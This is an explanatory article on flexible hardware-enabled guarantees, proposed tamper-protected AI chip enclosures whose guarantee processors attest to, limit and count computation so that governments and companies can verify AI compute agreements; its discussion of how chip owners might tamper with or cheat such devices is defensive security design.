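# Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: AI chips in sealed enclosures with rules that can be updated

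## What is proposed and where it came from

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a proposed security system for the chips that train and run AI. The design would put each chip in a tamper-protected enclosure with a small second processor. That processor would keep track of what the chip does, sign statements about it that outsiders can check and, in some configurations, block uses that break a rule. The rules could change after the chips left the factory, but only with the approval of parties named in advance, possibly several governments. Some parts exist as early prototypes, but the whole device is still a proposal.

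Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are meant to help rivals trust each other's promises about AI. Suppose two states would each accept a limit on the size of the models they train if the other did too. Each would want evidence, but neither could risk showing the obvious kinds, which are training logs, source code and the models themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) adds that such openness could make a race worse by giving technology to the competitor. An inspector whom both sides trusted could look at everything and report only whether the promise had been kept. Such a party may exist within one country, where *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that cloud companies could do the checking for a domestic regulator. There is no obvious candidate between major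 powers, so the flexHEG would take on that role. Chips are a practical place to attach such promises because the most advanced AI development needs very large numbers of them and few companies can make them.

### The device and the machines around it

The proposed design is built around an AI accelerator, or AI chip, which does the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are examples. Beside it would sit a much smaller and simpler guarantee processor, with a public design so that anyone could audit it. In the version that Petrie and colleagues describe, this processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside, so it can read what goes in and out, encrypt what leaves and sign claims about the work. A secure enclosure would surround both, along with the accelerator's memory. If someone tried to break in, a tamper-detection system would erase the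 secret keys inside. It could also permanently disable the accelerator, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses on the chip.

A ruleset is the set of rules that the guarantee processor enforces at a given moment. An owner could also run a flexHEG that blocks nothing and use it only to back up claims. A typical claim would be that a model took fewer than a stated number of FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) to train. The guarantee processors on all the chips involved would add up their counts and reveal only that the total was under the limit. To keep rules and security fixes current, a device could require new firmware at intervals, such as every three months, and stop the accelerator if none arrived.

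In a data centre, accelerators sit in servers, computers that also hold ordinary processors (CPUs) to manage them. The servers sit in racks, cabinets that supply power, cooling and cabling. Nvidia's NVL72, the rack that Petrie and Aarne describe, holds 72 accelerators, four to a server tray. Network cards (network interface controllers, or NICs) carry data between racks, so they are one candidate for the guarantee processor's job. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048. A claim about one chip is therefore of little use until the guarantee processors can combine their records.

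Most of the remaining terms come from ordinary computer security. A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, because the check fails if even one character has changed. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a device. With secure boot, a device starts only if its firmware carries the manufacturer's valid signature. Rollback protection adds a version number in secure memory, so that the owner cannot return to an older release with a known security flaw.

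In attestation, the device instead holds the private key, and it signs a statement about its hardware and the software it is running. Both techniques are already in use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives examples including the iPhone and Google's data centres. Mechanisms on the iPhone's chip keep out unauthorised applications, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

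Both techniques are weaker against an attacker who has physical access to the chip. A signed statement can be trusted only while the key stays secret. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot, in which the attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, so that the check passes by mistake. Chips can include defences against this, and the enclosure would keep the attacker from reaching the chip.

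### One chip, from factory to data centre

Rival states could rely on a particular device only if they also trusted how it was made, tested and transported. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch what that might take. The device's guarantee processor would be made in a factory whose machines could produce only the agreed design unless a representative of an international body authorised another. Cameras would monitor the production line, and each major bloc might keep one person on site. The finished processor would go to a randomly chosen testing site run by someone other than the manufacturer. The parts, and later the assembled device, would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging, which shows whether anyone has opened it.

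Before delivery, testers would pick perhaps one device in a thousand at random, probe its behaviour, tamper with it to see whether it disables itself, and image the chip in detail to compare it with the agreed design. If *p* is the share they sample and *n* the number of sabotaged devices, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a sampling rate of one in a thousand, the chance is 63% with a thousand sabotaged devices and about 1% with ten. Sampling at this rate would make large-scale sabotage risky but do almost nothing to catch a handful of doctored chips, and one may be enough to steal a finished model. The other layers have to protect against small-scale sabotage. One of them is to give each customer a random selection of devices, so that a saboteur could not arrange to buy the sabotaged ones.

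At the data centre, the chip's owner and location would go into a registry. The device would attest to its state when asked, and it could log every period without power, which the owner would have to explain. Inspectors would check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. Broken chips would go to a trusted facility to be destroyed.

The registry is the part most likely to put owners off. Aarne and Petrie think a flexHEG system could do without one if the enclosures were perfectly tamper-proof, if the devices could block every violation, leaving none to punish, and if chips without the mechanism were not a concern. They think it very unlikely that all three conditions would hold when states first came to depend on the technology.

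### Covert and overt adversaries

How strong the device must be depends on who wants to defeat it. In computer security, an adversary is anyone who tries to get around a protection, and CNAS notes that this can simply be a company evading regulations. A covert adversary cheats only if it can stay undetected, while an overt one is willing to break the rules openly.

Petrie and Aarne expect AI companies under domestic regulation to hide any cheating. Because staff might report the company, they expect it to involve only a small circle of trusted employees and few devices, perhaps ones that the company could later list as lost. Their own example, the Volkswagen emissions scandal, doesn't fit this expectation well, because dozens of employees took part in the technical changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed.

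A state that has agreed to let others verify its conduct also counts as a covert adversary, since verification would be pointless if the state were willing to break the agreement openly. It would cheat on a larger scale, with hundreds of specialists and possibly a role in designing or making the device, which would let it plant a weakness for later use. Overt adversaries become a concern when the device has to hold a state to a promise about the future, because a government that had decided to break its promise could openly assign thousands of experts to defeat the protections on its own chips.

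The two cases call for different enclosures. Against a covert adversary, a tamper-evident enclosure can be enough, because the risk of discovery is a deterrent. A government that has already abandoned the agreement won't be deterred by evidence of tampering, so the enclosure must be tamper-responsive, meaning that it detects the attack and disables the accelerator before the attacker reaches the guarantee processor or its keys. In both cases, Petrie and Aarne ask only for an enclosure that would cost most attackers more to defeat than they would gain. That cost depends on the attacker's goal, since a thief after secret data may need to open one device, while a state escaping licence limits might need to open thousands or millions.

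### Origins

The idea of putting rules on AI chips is older than the name flexHEG. In January 2024 CNAS proposed "on-chip governance", which would put a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working without up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence. The most promising early use was enforcing US export controls. Onni Aarne co-wrote both this proposal and the later flexHEG reports.

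The flexHEG concept came from David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo of August 2024, set two requirements that together were meant to distinguish the idea from earlier schemes. First, there must be no technically viable way to bypass the compliance check and keep the device working, even with sophisticated tampering. Second, the people who decide the rules must be able to change them without changing the hardware. The memo set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It also listed a benefit for wary governments, which was that checking compliance on the chip would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking or human inspections.

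*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report dated 23 August that Dalrymple co-wrote, gave a fuller account. It presented the device as a substitute for the missing trusted third party. A firmware update would need signatures from at least *k* of *n* authorised parties, and owners could always return to a simple baseline ruleset, such as a cap on the number of chips working together. ARIA commissioned three longer reports, dated April 2025 and posted on the preprint server arXiv in June 2025. One gives an overview, another covers the engineering options, and the third covers uses between states.

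### The original vision and the 2025 definition

In an appendix to the overview, Petrie and colleagues describe Dalrymple's original vision and explain why they loosened it. In that vision, the device would enforce a public, multilateral ruleset entirely by itself, with bug-free software and an enclosure that nobody could breach. It would never report back to an authority ("phone home"), and no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The ruleset would also restrict later rulesets so that, for instance, no update could require chips to report back.

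Speaking for himself in *flexHEG*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Dalrymple still holds to a strict definition, based on who must be able to trust the device for what. Owners must be confident that it will never help an authority to secretly read or alter their data, even after later firmware updates. The governing authority must be confident that it can stop forbidden computations, whatever the owner tries. Owners must also be able to see the policies that could stop them. The device should do all this on machines with no outgoing connection, and new rules could arrive as often as every ten minutes so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency.

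The 2025 definition keeps the open design, the updates and the principle that basic functions should not depend on contact with an outside party. It no longer requires enforcement, so a device that produces evidence but blocks nothing still counts as a flexHEG. It also now allows owners to send some information to others, voluntarily or because a government compels them, although the device itself would almost never force them to.

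Petrie and colleagues argue that a chip cannot detect malicious intent, because intent is not a property of a computation. It also cannot test for many kinds of model safety while the developer tries to fool it, because nobody can yet define them precisely enough. If a chip cannot judge intent or safety alone, some information has to go to people who can.

A system with no registry and no inspections would need its checks, update process and enclosure all to be nearly flawless, and no one could justify that much confidence in a technology before it had been widely used. Early versions would therefore need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need to know where the chips are. This withdraws an advantage the memo had claimed eight months earlier, that the system would need neither a registry nor inspections.

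The strict version also faces political problems. States might see a binding international ruleset on their own chips as a breach of sovereignty, and Petrie and colleagues think such a ruleset could be less stable than an agreement that relies mainly on verification. They also doubt that early devices could restrict future rules, or that those with the power to write the rules would choose to limit themselves.

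They conclude that the most likely way to keep the spirit of the original, in which no chip forces its owner to report or to reveal a location, is to build devices for verification, perhaps with commitments that owners impose on themselves, and to leave out forced updates. This protects owners, but if they can decline every update, new rules bind only those who choose to install them. The device can then no longer give every party confidence that no other could break the agreed rules, which the memo had asked it to do.

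## The guarantee processor

A flexHEG depends on its guarantee processor, whether the device enforces rules or only backs up its owner's claims. The processor observes what the accelerator does, computes whether that fits a claim or a rule, signs the result and keeps time. In devices that enforce rules, it also blocks the accelerator. How well it can do these jobs depends largely on where it is located.

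### The five jobs

Petrie and Aarne discuss five sources of data that the guarantee processor could use to observe an accelerator's work. The sources differ in how much they reveal and in how much they depend on the accelerator reporting accurately.

| Data source | What it shows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The model and data in use, which the processor can record as snapshots | An attacker may be able to fake readings that travel through other components |
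| Instructions | The programs, called kernels, that the accelerator receives | Useful only if the accelerator carries them out faithfully |
| Network traffic | How accelerators share out a job and combine their results | Reveals little about the work inside one chip |
| Performance counters | Numbers of operations, memory accesses and transfers | The accelerator produces the counts itself |
| Power use | Roughly what kind of work the chip is doing | Coarse, though hard to fake without altering the hardware |

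Using several sources at once makes cheating harder, because an attacker has to falsify all of them consistently.

For the computing job, Petrie and Aarne suggest a processor fast enough to check the work of one of the 192 identical computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the accelerator in the NVL72 rack. This processor would have about 0.5% of the accelerator's speed and could repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations to compare the answers. They add that a slower one might be enough.

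Signing requires a private key, a source of random numbers for making new keys, and cryptographic circuits that don't leak the key through their timing or power use. Petrie and Aarne would also like signatures that a quantum computer could not forge.

Any rule with a date in it needs a clock that the owner cannot set back. Counting the processor's own cycles is an alternative, but an owner could then leave a chip idle and save its allowance for later.

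The guarantee processor can block the accelerator from working and later lift the block, whereas the tamper response may destroy the accelerator permanently. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Ordinary software could do some of this on the CPU that manages the accelerators. Many modern CPUs have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that other software cannot read or alter and that can attest to which program is running inside it. Petrie and Aarne object that the owner could run different software without the checks, and that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in TEEs, which are part of large CPUs built mainly for speed. A dedicated processor can be much simpler, and publishing its design would not give away the accelerator's trade secrets.

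Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could also verify some claims without new hardware. According to *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), these proofs still require far too much computation to be practical for AI.

### Where it could sit

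A guarantee processor close to the accelerator's arithmetic can monitor more activity and is harder to feed false information, but only the accelerator's designer can put it there. The six main positions make this tradeoff differently. Several involve PCIe, the standard connection for plugging cards into a server.

| Position | What it can see | How easily an attacker could fake its readings | Who would have to cooperate |
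|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator die | Potentially everything on the chip | Hardest, because the signals stay on the chip | Accelerator designer |
| Chiplet (a small separate die) beside it | Data entering and leaving the main die, if the designer routes it that way | Hard, because the attacker must work inside the chip package | Accelerator designer |
| Memory stack | The model, data and intermediate results | Hard, for the same reason | Memory maker and accelerator designer |
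| Network card | Traffic between servers, plus direct reads of accelerator memory | Hard for traffic, easier for memory reads | Card maker and data-centre operator |
| Server management module | Power use and perhaps memory | Easier, because it is off the main data path | Data-centre operator |
| Spare PCIe slot | Memory, by direct reads | Easier, because the reads pass through other components | Data-centre operator, and possibly the accelerator designer |

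Some of the hardware already exists on the die. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small processors on each GPU, and one of them can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. New firmware could give these processors guarantee functions, but the manufacturer would have to sign it, and outsiders would struggle to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does.

A purpose-built block on the die would be more secure but slow to deploy. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding one to all leading designs would take one to four years. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that older chips would stay useful for the most advanced training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work.

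Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator also closes a gap in the supply chain, since a smuggler could intercept accelerators before a separate processor is attached. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues suggests pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that an accelerator refuses to run without its own guarantee processor. The report still favors a separate chip, mainly because outsiders could audit it more easily than a block inside a closed accelerator, but also because one design could work with several makes of accelerator.

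The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack would be a good place for the guarantee processor if it could run programs. Every leading accelerator needs HBM, which is hard to make and varies less between brands than accelerators do. In April 2025 HBM stacks had little or no programmable computing ability, although large memory makers such as Samsung were trying to add it.

A guarantee processor could be added most quickly at the positions furthest from the die. Each tray in an NVL72 rack has eight PCIe slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty, and Nvidia lets other companies' devices read its accelerators' memory directly. However, Nvidia's confidential computing, which runs accelerator work inside a TEE, blocked such reads in the version that Petrie and Aarne describe, so an owner who turned on confidential computing would have cut off the guarantee processor's access to memory. The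 management module, which monitors the server, is easy to swap and matters less to performance, but data reaches it by side routes that an attacker could more easily tamper with.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the best option for a team outside the chip industry. It carries real traffic, and other manufacturers can substitute their own, as Amazon does in its NVL72 systems. They estimate that assessing existing cards would take two to four person-years, and that designing an open guarantee processor that could go into future cards would take 10 to 40. More work would be needed after that, because large cloud companies have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which would be costly to replace.

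### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor an interlock when it sits between the accelerator and everything outside, as in the basic design. The main advantage of this position is that the processor can treat the accelerator as a black box. The interlock can identify what went in, what came out and which other device each piece of data came from without the accelerator's cooperation, so the designer has to reveal less and engineers can adapt the system to a new accelerator more quickly.

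Seeing these flows matters because an accelerator in a training run, viewed alone, appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, while the connections between thousands of accelerators show that they are working on a single model.

The black-box argument is weaker for measuring how much work the accelerator does. To count operations, Petrie and Aarne's scheme has the interlock use performance counters, kernels or power readings. The counters come from the accelerator itself, and the kernels are good evidence only if the accelerator runs them as written. Repeating a sample of the calculations would reduce this dependence, but the interlock would then need information about which calculation the accelerator was supposed to do. IFP's claim that the interlock provides robust verification without trust in the rest of the hardware is fair for data flows but too strong for counts of work.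 The IFP essay also isn't independent support, since its author worked on the flexHEG reports.

The argument also depends on where the enclosure ends. In an NVL72 rack, the 72 accelerators exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast interconnect, which bypasses the network cards. Instructions from the CPU in the same tray also reach the accelerator without crossing the network. A guarantee processor on the network card would therefore miss much of what one accelerator receives. If a single enclosure surrounded the whole rack, the rack would be the black box, and data would enter and leave through the cards. The rack's separate network for storage and the internet would need the same protection.

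Moving the interlock inwards solves that problem but requires it to handle far more data. The H100, an Nvidia accelerator older than Blackwell, exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe. An interlock on these paths might also need upgrading whenever accelerators get faster, whereas a passive power meter could stay in place. Petrie and Aarne describe a less demanding version in which other hardware moves and encrypts the data and the guarantee processor only reads it from a buffer.

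### Forming an encrypted cluster

In a large job, the accelerators exchange data over cables that the owner controls. The owner could tap those cables, alter the messages or secretly connect two clusters that were supposed to be separate. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processors encrypt the traffic and control the keys.

Their protocol uses two kinds of encryption. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. This is slow, so the protocol uses it only to distribute session keys. A session key both encrypts and decrypts data using AES-GCM, a common and much faster method that also detects changes to the message.

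1. Before the job starts, the system receives a map of the network, listing every device and which others it may send data to.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the map and lists the devices that it needs to send to.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices. In one version it asks an outside governance system, which sends the keys with a certificate of approval and can set limits on time or bandwidth. In the other it looks them up in a table stored locally.
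4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys it has received and can check that it has approval to communicate with the senders.
7. It loads the approved keys into the circuit that decrypts incoming data, and the job can begin.

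The choice in step 3 between a governance system and the local table has political consequences. A governance system could allow an authority to require a report on the make-up of every cluster before any work began, whereas the local table could allow a data centre to run without an outside connection, as the original flexHEG vision required. The accelerator's manufacturer would normally supply the table. For use between rival states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own copy, so that anyone could compare them.

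A sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, because AI jobs often send the same data to many devices at once. Since every recipient holds a copy of the key, an attacker who broke into one device could read whatever its partners sent under their session keys and forge messages in their names. To expose forgeries, a sender could occasionally sign a digest of its past messages with its private key, which the recipients don't have, but this would not stop the eavesdropping.

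If all 16,000 accelerators in a cluster of the size Meta used for Llama 3 had to communicate directly, each guarantee processor would encrypt its session key 15,999 times. Petrie and Aarne think that sending approvals through a central service could reduce this work. Network switches that speed up training by combining results in transit would also have to become flexHEG devices, because they cannot combine data they cannot read.

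### What encryption costs

To see whether an accelerator could afford all this encryption, Petrie and Aarne made an order-of-magnitude estimate for the H100. The strong version of AES puts data through 14 rounds of about four operations, or roughly 50 operations per byte. Checking that nobody has altered the data adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the share of its capacity that encryption would use is

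share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

| Connection | Bandwidth | Operations per second for encryption | Share of the H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | about 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10¹³ | about 3% |
| Memory | 3 TB/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 11% |

Petrie and Aarne print the memory bandwidth in their PCIe line by mistake. Their answer of 0.5% is the one that 128 GB/s gives.

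They also use the result as a rough guide to the extra power and circuit area. Elsewhere they guess that data-centre owners would normally tolerate 1–2% in added cost, 5% if regulation demanded it and 20% if there were high-level political support. The measures aren't identical, but by that scale PCIe encryption looks easy, NVLink encryption looks possible under regulation, and memory encryption would need strong political support. Memory encryption may be unnecessary, because the flexHEG enclosure is meant to surround the memory as well as the accelerator. It would matter if only the accelerator chip were protected.

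Dedicated circuits could make the actual overhead lower, and they need not slow the data much. AES-GCM can prepare a stream of scrambling values before the data arrives, combine the two almost instantly, and send the authenticity check afterwards. It needs a new starting number for each message, because repeating one even once could let an attacker work out the secret key. If an interlock is too slow to protect all the data, it could check the authenticity of a random portion.

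Some of this encryption already exists. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an undated blog post by elsiejang1, dates confidential computing on GPUs to 2023. By April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, the H100 could encrypt its PCIe traffic, with some added delay, and network cards could encrypt up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second. Nvidia had suggested that Blackwell might encrypt NVLink, but had published no details. Nvidia's early-access software protected work within one server, but not yet jobs spread over several, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

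In March 2026, still only some CPUs and certain accelerators, mainly in data centres, supported trusted execution environments (TEEs), according to *TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas et al., 2026), a paper on trusted hardware. A job that spans different kinds of chip needs improvised protection for the links between them.

### Nitro cards and guarded tiles

Amazon's Nitro system is the commercial product most similar to a network-card interlock. It moves security-sensitive work from the server's main processor to Amazon's own network card, which keeps the virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) apart from each other. The card is simpler than a CPU, so it has fewer weak points for an attacker to exploit. Amazon has also been adding custom cards to encrypt all traffic between servers.

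Nitro is good evidence that a security processor can work on the data path of commercial servers. Amazon designs the card, controls its firmware and runs the data center, so Nitro provides little evidence that such a processor can restrain a server's owner. A flexHEG has to work even when the operator is trying to defeat it.

Academic designs put the guard much closer to the computation. TeeM3, from the Barkhausen Institut in Dresden, divides a chip into tiles that each hold a processor core, an accelerator or memory. A "trusted communication unit" sits between each tile and the network that links them. Tiles can communicate only over channels that the operating system has opened. Once a tile locks itself, the operating system can propose changes to its channels but cannot impose them. It can still reset the tile, which ends the program there. The unit then counts the reset and treats the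 old channels as invalid, so a new program cannot impersonate the old one.

The unit checks traffic and does not depend on how the tile works, so the same unit can guard any kind of processor. The black-box argument for the interlock applies here on a smaller scale. The unit that Asmussen and colleagues tested needed 57% as much logic as a simple processor core and 18% as much as a more powerful one. Protection slowed access to main memory by less than 1.5%, but it slowed access to the fastest on-chip memory by up to 20%, because that memory responds in a single clock cycle and any added check is a large delay by comparison. In three tests that used small accelerators to encrypt or hash data, the total slowdown stayed below 5%.

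These numbers come from a prototype running at 100 MHz or less, without the large data flows of AI training. Asmussen and colleagues intend the design for robots, medical devices and cars. Their threat model covers physical attacks only if the chip also encrypts its memory, so the design would still need something like the flexHEG enclosure.

Asmussen and colleagues also compare how much hardware a user must trust in rival designs. AccShield, which protects machine-learning accelerators in the cloud, needs 5.8 times as much logic as TeeM3, while HECTOR-V needs only about a quarter as much. They find it unclear how several protected programs could cooperate on HECTOR-V, and they warn against reading too much into such comparisons. Another design, HETEE, leaves the chips unchanged and attaches a separate computer running Linux as the security controller. This resembles a guarantee processor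 in a PCIe slot, but an inspector would also have to check a full operating system.

### Checking a processor that nobody trusts

Chip owners fear that the guarantee processor hides a function for spying or sabotage, while their rivals fear that it hides a switch that lets the owner cheat.

Engineers already publish open designs for a related component, the root of trust, which holds a device's keys and checks its firmware at start-up. Examples include OpenTitan and Caliptra, the latter meant for data-centre chips. Petrie and Aarne think that existing designs like these could meet at least a minimal version of their requirements and serve as a foundation for a full guarantee processor. They contrast these open designs with Intel's Management Engine, a small supervisory processor inside many Intel CPUs, whose design is closed and deliberately obscured.

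Publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. The random scans and joint factory supervision described earlier would help, but could still miss a few doctored chips.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a regular grid of general-purpose circuits that the user configures after manufacture, offers a different kind of check. Auditors could inspect the configuration publicly, and the regular grid might make physical alterations easier to spot. Devices could also use different configurations that do the same thing, so that the part of the grid handling the secret keys varies from one device to the next. This would make it hard for a saboteur at the factory to plant a malicious circuit. TeeM3's low clock speed on an FPGA gives some idea of how much slower such a processor would be. An FPGA may be better suited to checking rules than to encrypting fast links.

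The remaining hardware option is to put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device. All three would run the same instructions, and if one disagreed, the other two would outvote it. Suppose each had an independent 10% chance of containing a backdoor. The chance that at least two did would be 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. However, the chance that at least one did would rise to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Each processor would handle the owner's secrets, and a compromised one might leak them through a channel that the vote doesn't cover. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a single compromised processor could be used for sabotage. Voting also wouldn't protect against a flaw in the firmware that all three share.

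Firmware needs its own audit. Under the interim report's proposal, chip owners could compile updates themselves from published source code, which would help them confirm that a signed update contained nothing extra. Davidad argues that software with no exploitable bugs is possible, citing HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. If he is right, the guarantee processor's small amount of code would be a large advantage, because short programs are easier to verify. An owner would still need the scans, the FPGAs or the voting processors to trust the circuits that run the code.

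## What a device can prove, promise or enforce

Once outsiders trust the guarantee processor, it can use what it observes to support a claim about past use, hold an owner to a commitment, enforce a rule that other people set, or block certain work until an authority allows it. Petrie and colleagues call all four of these guarantees, but the four differ in who has control.

A promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations illustrates the differences. The threshold has a precedent in a US executive order that temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). Meta used 16,000 H100s for Llama 3. At their peak rate for 8-bit numbers, that many chips would need about 37 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training takes longer, because it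 rarely reaches peak speed and usually needs higher precision.

### Four kinds of guarantee

| Guarantee | Who decides | What happens if the owner tries to pass 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Verified claim | The owner, who chooses whether to provide evidence | The run goes ahead, but the owner can no longer prove compliance |
| Binding commitment | The owner, who then cannot withdraw for a set time | The device blocks the run until the commitment ends |
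| Enforced rule | Whoever has the power to change the ruleset | The device blocks the run |
| Case-by-case permission | The authority that issues licences | The device blocks the run unless it holds a valid licence |

A verified claim is evidence about the past. It is fairly simple to show that one model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, but a promise to stay under that limit covers every model the owner might have trained, including any it has kept secret. To prove that no model exceeded the limit, the owner would have to account for everything its chips did, which is called compute accounting. Suppose a data centre could have performed 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, and verified records of small jobs and idle time explain 4.4 × 10²⁶ of them. The remaining 0.6 × 10²⁶ is too little to train a model over the limit. But two such sites could together hide a run that exceeds it, so a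 verifier would have to add up the gaps at all of the owner's sites.

Verification cannot make anyone comply, or even make them keep providing evidence. Aarne and Petrie expect the pressure to come from outside the device, for example from sanctions or a refusal to sell more chips. Verification also does not cover data centres without flexHEGs. Observers could partly close that gap by matching every publicly available model to a verified training run. A developer could still train a forbidden model in secret, but releasing it would expose the training run.

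With a binding commitment, the owner puts a limit on its own chips for a fixed period, and the devices prove to others that the owner cannot remove it. Rivals could make matching commitments without giving anyone the power to write rules for them. If each side also promised to renew well before its commitment ran out, a missed renewal would give the others some warning. Each side may be reluctant to commit first, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns locking a fraction of their chips. But commitments that cover only known training centres add little, because an owner willing to break its word openly could move the work to chips without the mechanism.

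Under an enforced rule, the guarantee processor would refuse any operation that took a run past 10²⁶, including one that merged two earlier results whose combined count was too high. The rule would still work on a stolen chip, even if the new owner didn't care about sanctions. But the device must be able to check every part of the rule by itself, and whoever writes the rules gains easy control over what everyone's chips can do. An agreement that blocks violations also isn't necessarily more stable than one based on verification.

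Case-by-case permission lets an authority take account of facts that the chip cannot observe. A training run above 10²⁶ operations might need a cryptographic licence, which a regulator would grant after an audit. The licence would expire after a set time, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a stop signal. If the device needed a licence for all work, the authority could shut it down remotely by withholding one. Alternatively, a device without a licence could fall back to a simple baseline ruleset instead of stopping. If several governments shared this authority, the device could require signatures from all of them or accept a licence from any one. Proving that an authority has not issued a licence is much harder than proving that it has.

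### Receipts

Claims, commitments and rules about training all depend on the same kind of record. A guarantee processor would attach a receipt to each result, identifying the input data and what the accelerator did with them. Adding up the operations recorded in every device's receipts would give the total for the job, and outsiders would need to learn only that this total was below 10²⁶. A trained model's chain of receipts would go back to the random numbers that training started from.

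Receipts could also contain hashes of the training data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and altering the file changes the code, so a developer could later prove to an auditor which data it had used. Similar records of data transfers could show that a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, had reached only approved devices.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), confidential computing did not yet support jobs that use several GPUs, so existing attestation could not produce such receipts for a large training run.

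Someone also has to establish that a receipt describes the work correctly. Petrie and Aarne discuss four ways to do this:

- **Logs for auditors.** The device stores hashes of memory snapshots taken at random times. The developer later hands over the full snapshots, with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. This reveals a great deal and takes skilled engineers a long time to check.
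- **Automatic scanning.** Software looks for patterns typical of forbidden work, such as heavy traffic between chips. It needs no changes to the developer's code, but an overt adversary could keep modifying a job until it passed. A covert adversary has more to fear, because an improved scanner could later go back over the old logs.
- **Declared operations.** The developer declares each calculation and transfer, and the guarantee processor checks a sample.
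- **A restricted framework.** Developers can reach the hardware only through software that makes forbidden work impossible or easy to spot.

Petrie and Aarne would put most research effort into having developers declare each operation as it happens. Some common models, including mixtures of experts, cannot be fully declared in advance because the data determine which parts of the network run. Rice's theorem (1953) also implies that no general procedure can examine any program and decide how it will behave. A record of what the chip did avoids the problem.

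That record could become very large. If an accelerator ran ten kernels per second and each took one kilobyte to describe, it would add 10 kilobytes a second. A hundred thousand accelerators would add a gigabyte a second, and a million would add ten gigabytes a second, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write. Most checks on large clusters would therefore have to be spread over many devices. Counting operations is an exception, because each device can keep a short summary for the whole cluster.

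### Counting operations across many chips

A developer could simply report how it divides its computing power, but the report might be false. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a company that claims to use 80% of a data centre for running models and 20% for training, when the whole site is working on one training run. Their counter instead tracks all the work that could have contributed to a piece of data:

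1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again, leaving it off long enough to clear its memory.
2. The interlock creates a new session identity and sets its own operation count to zero.
3. It keeps a log with a separate count for each source, meaning each accelerator whose work could have affected its data. It updates its own count as the local accelerator works.
4. When it sends data, it attaches the whole log.
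5. When it receives data, it adds any new sources to its log. For a source already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

If *L*(*s*) is the receiver's count for source *s* and *M*(*s*) is the count that arrives with the data, the update is

*L*(*s*) ← max(*L*(*s*), *M*(*s*)),

and the total behind the data is the sum of *L*(*s*) over all sources. Taking the maximum is safe because a source's count only ever goes up, so the higher number already includes the lower one.

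In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | Log on the chip holding the result | Total from the log | A single running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives the result and does 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

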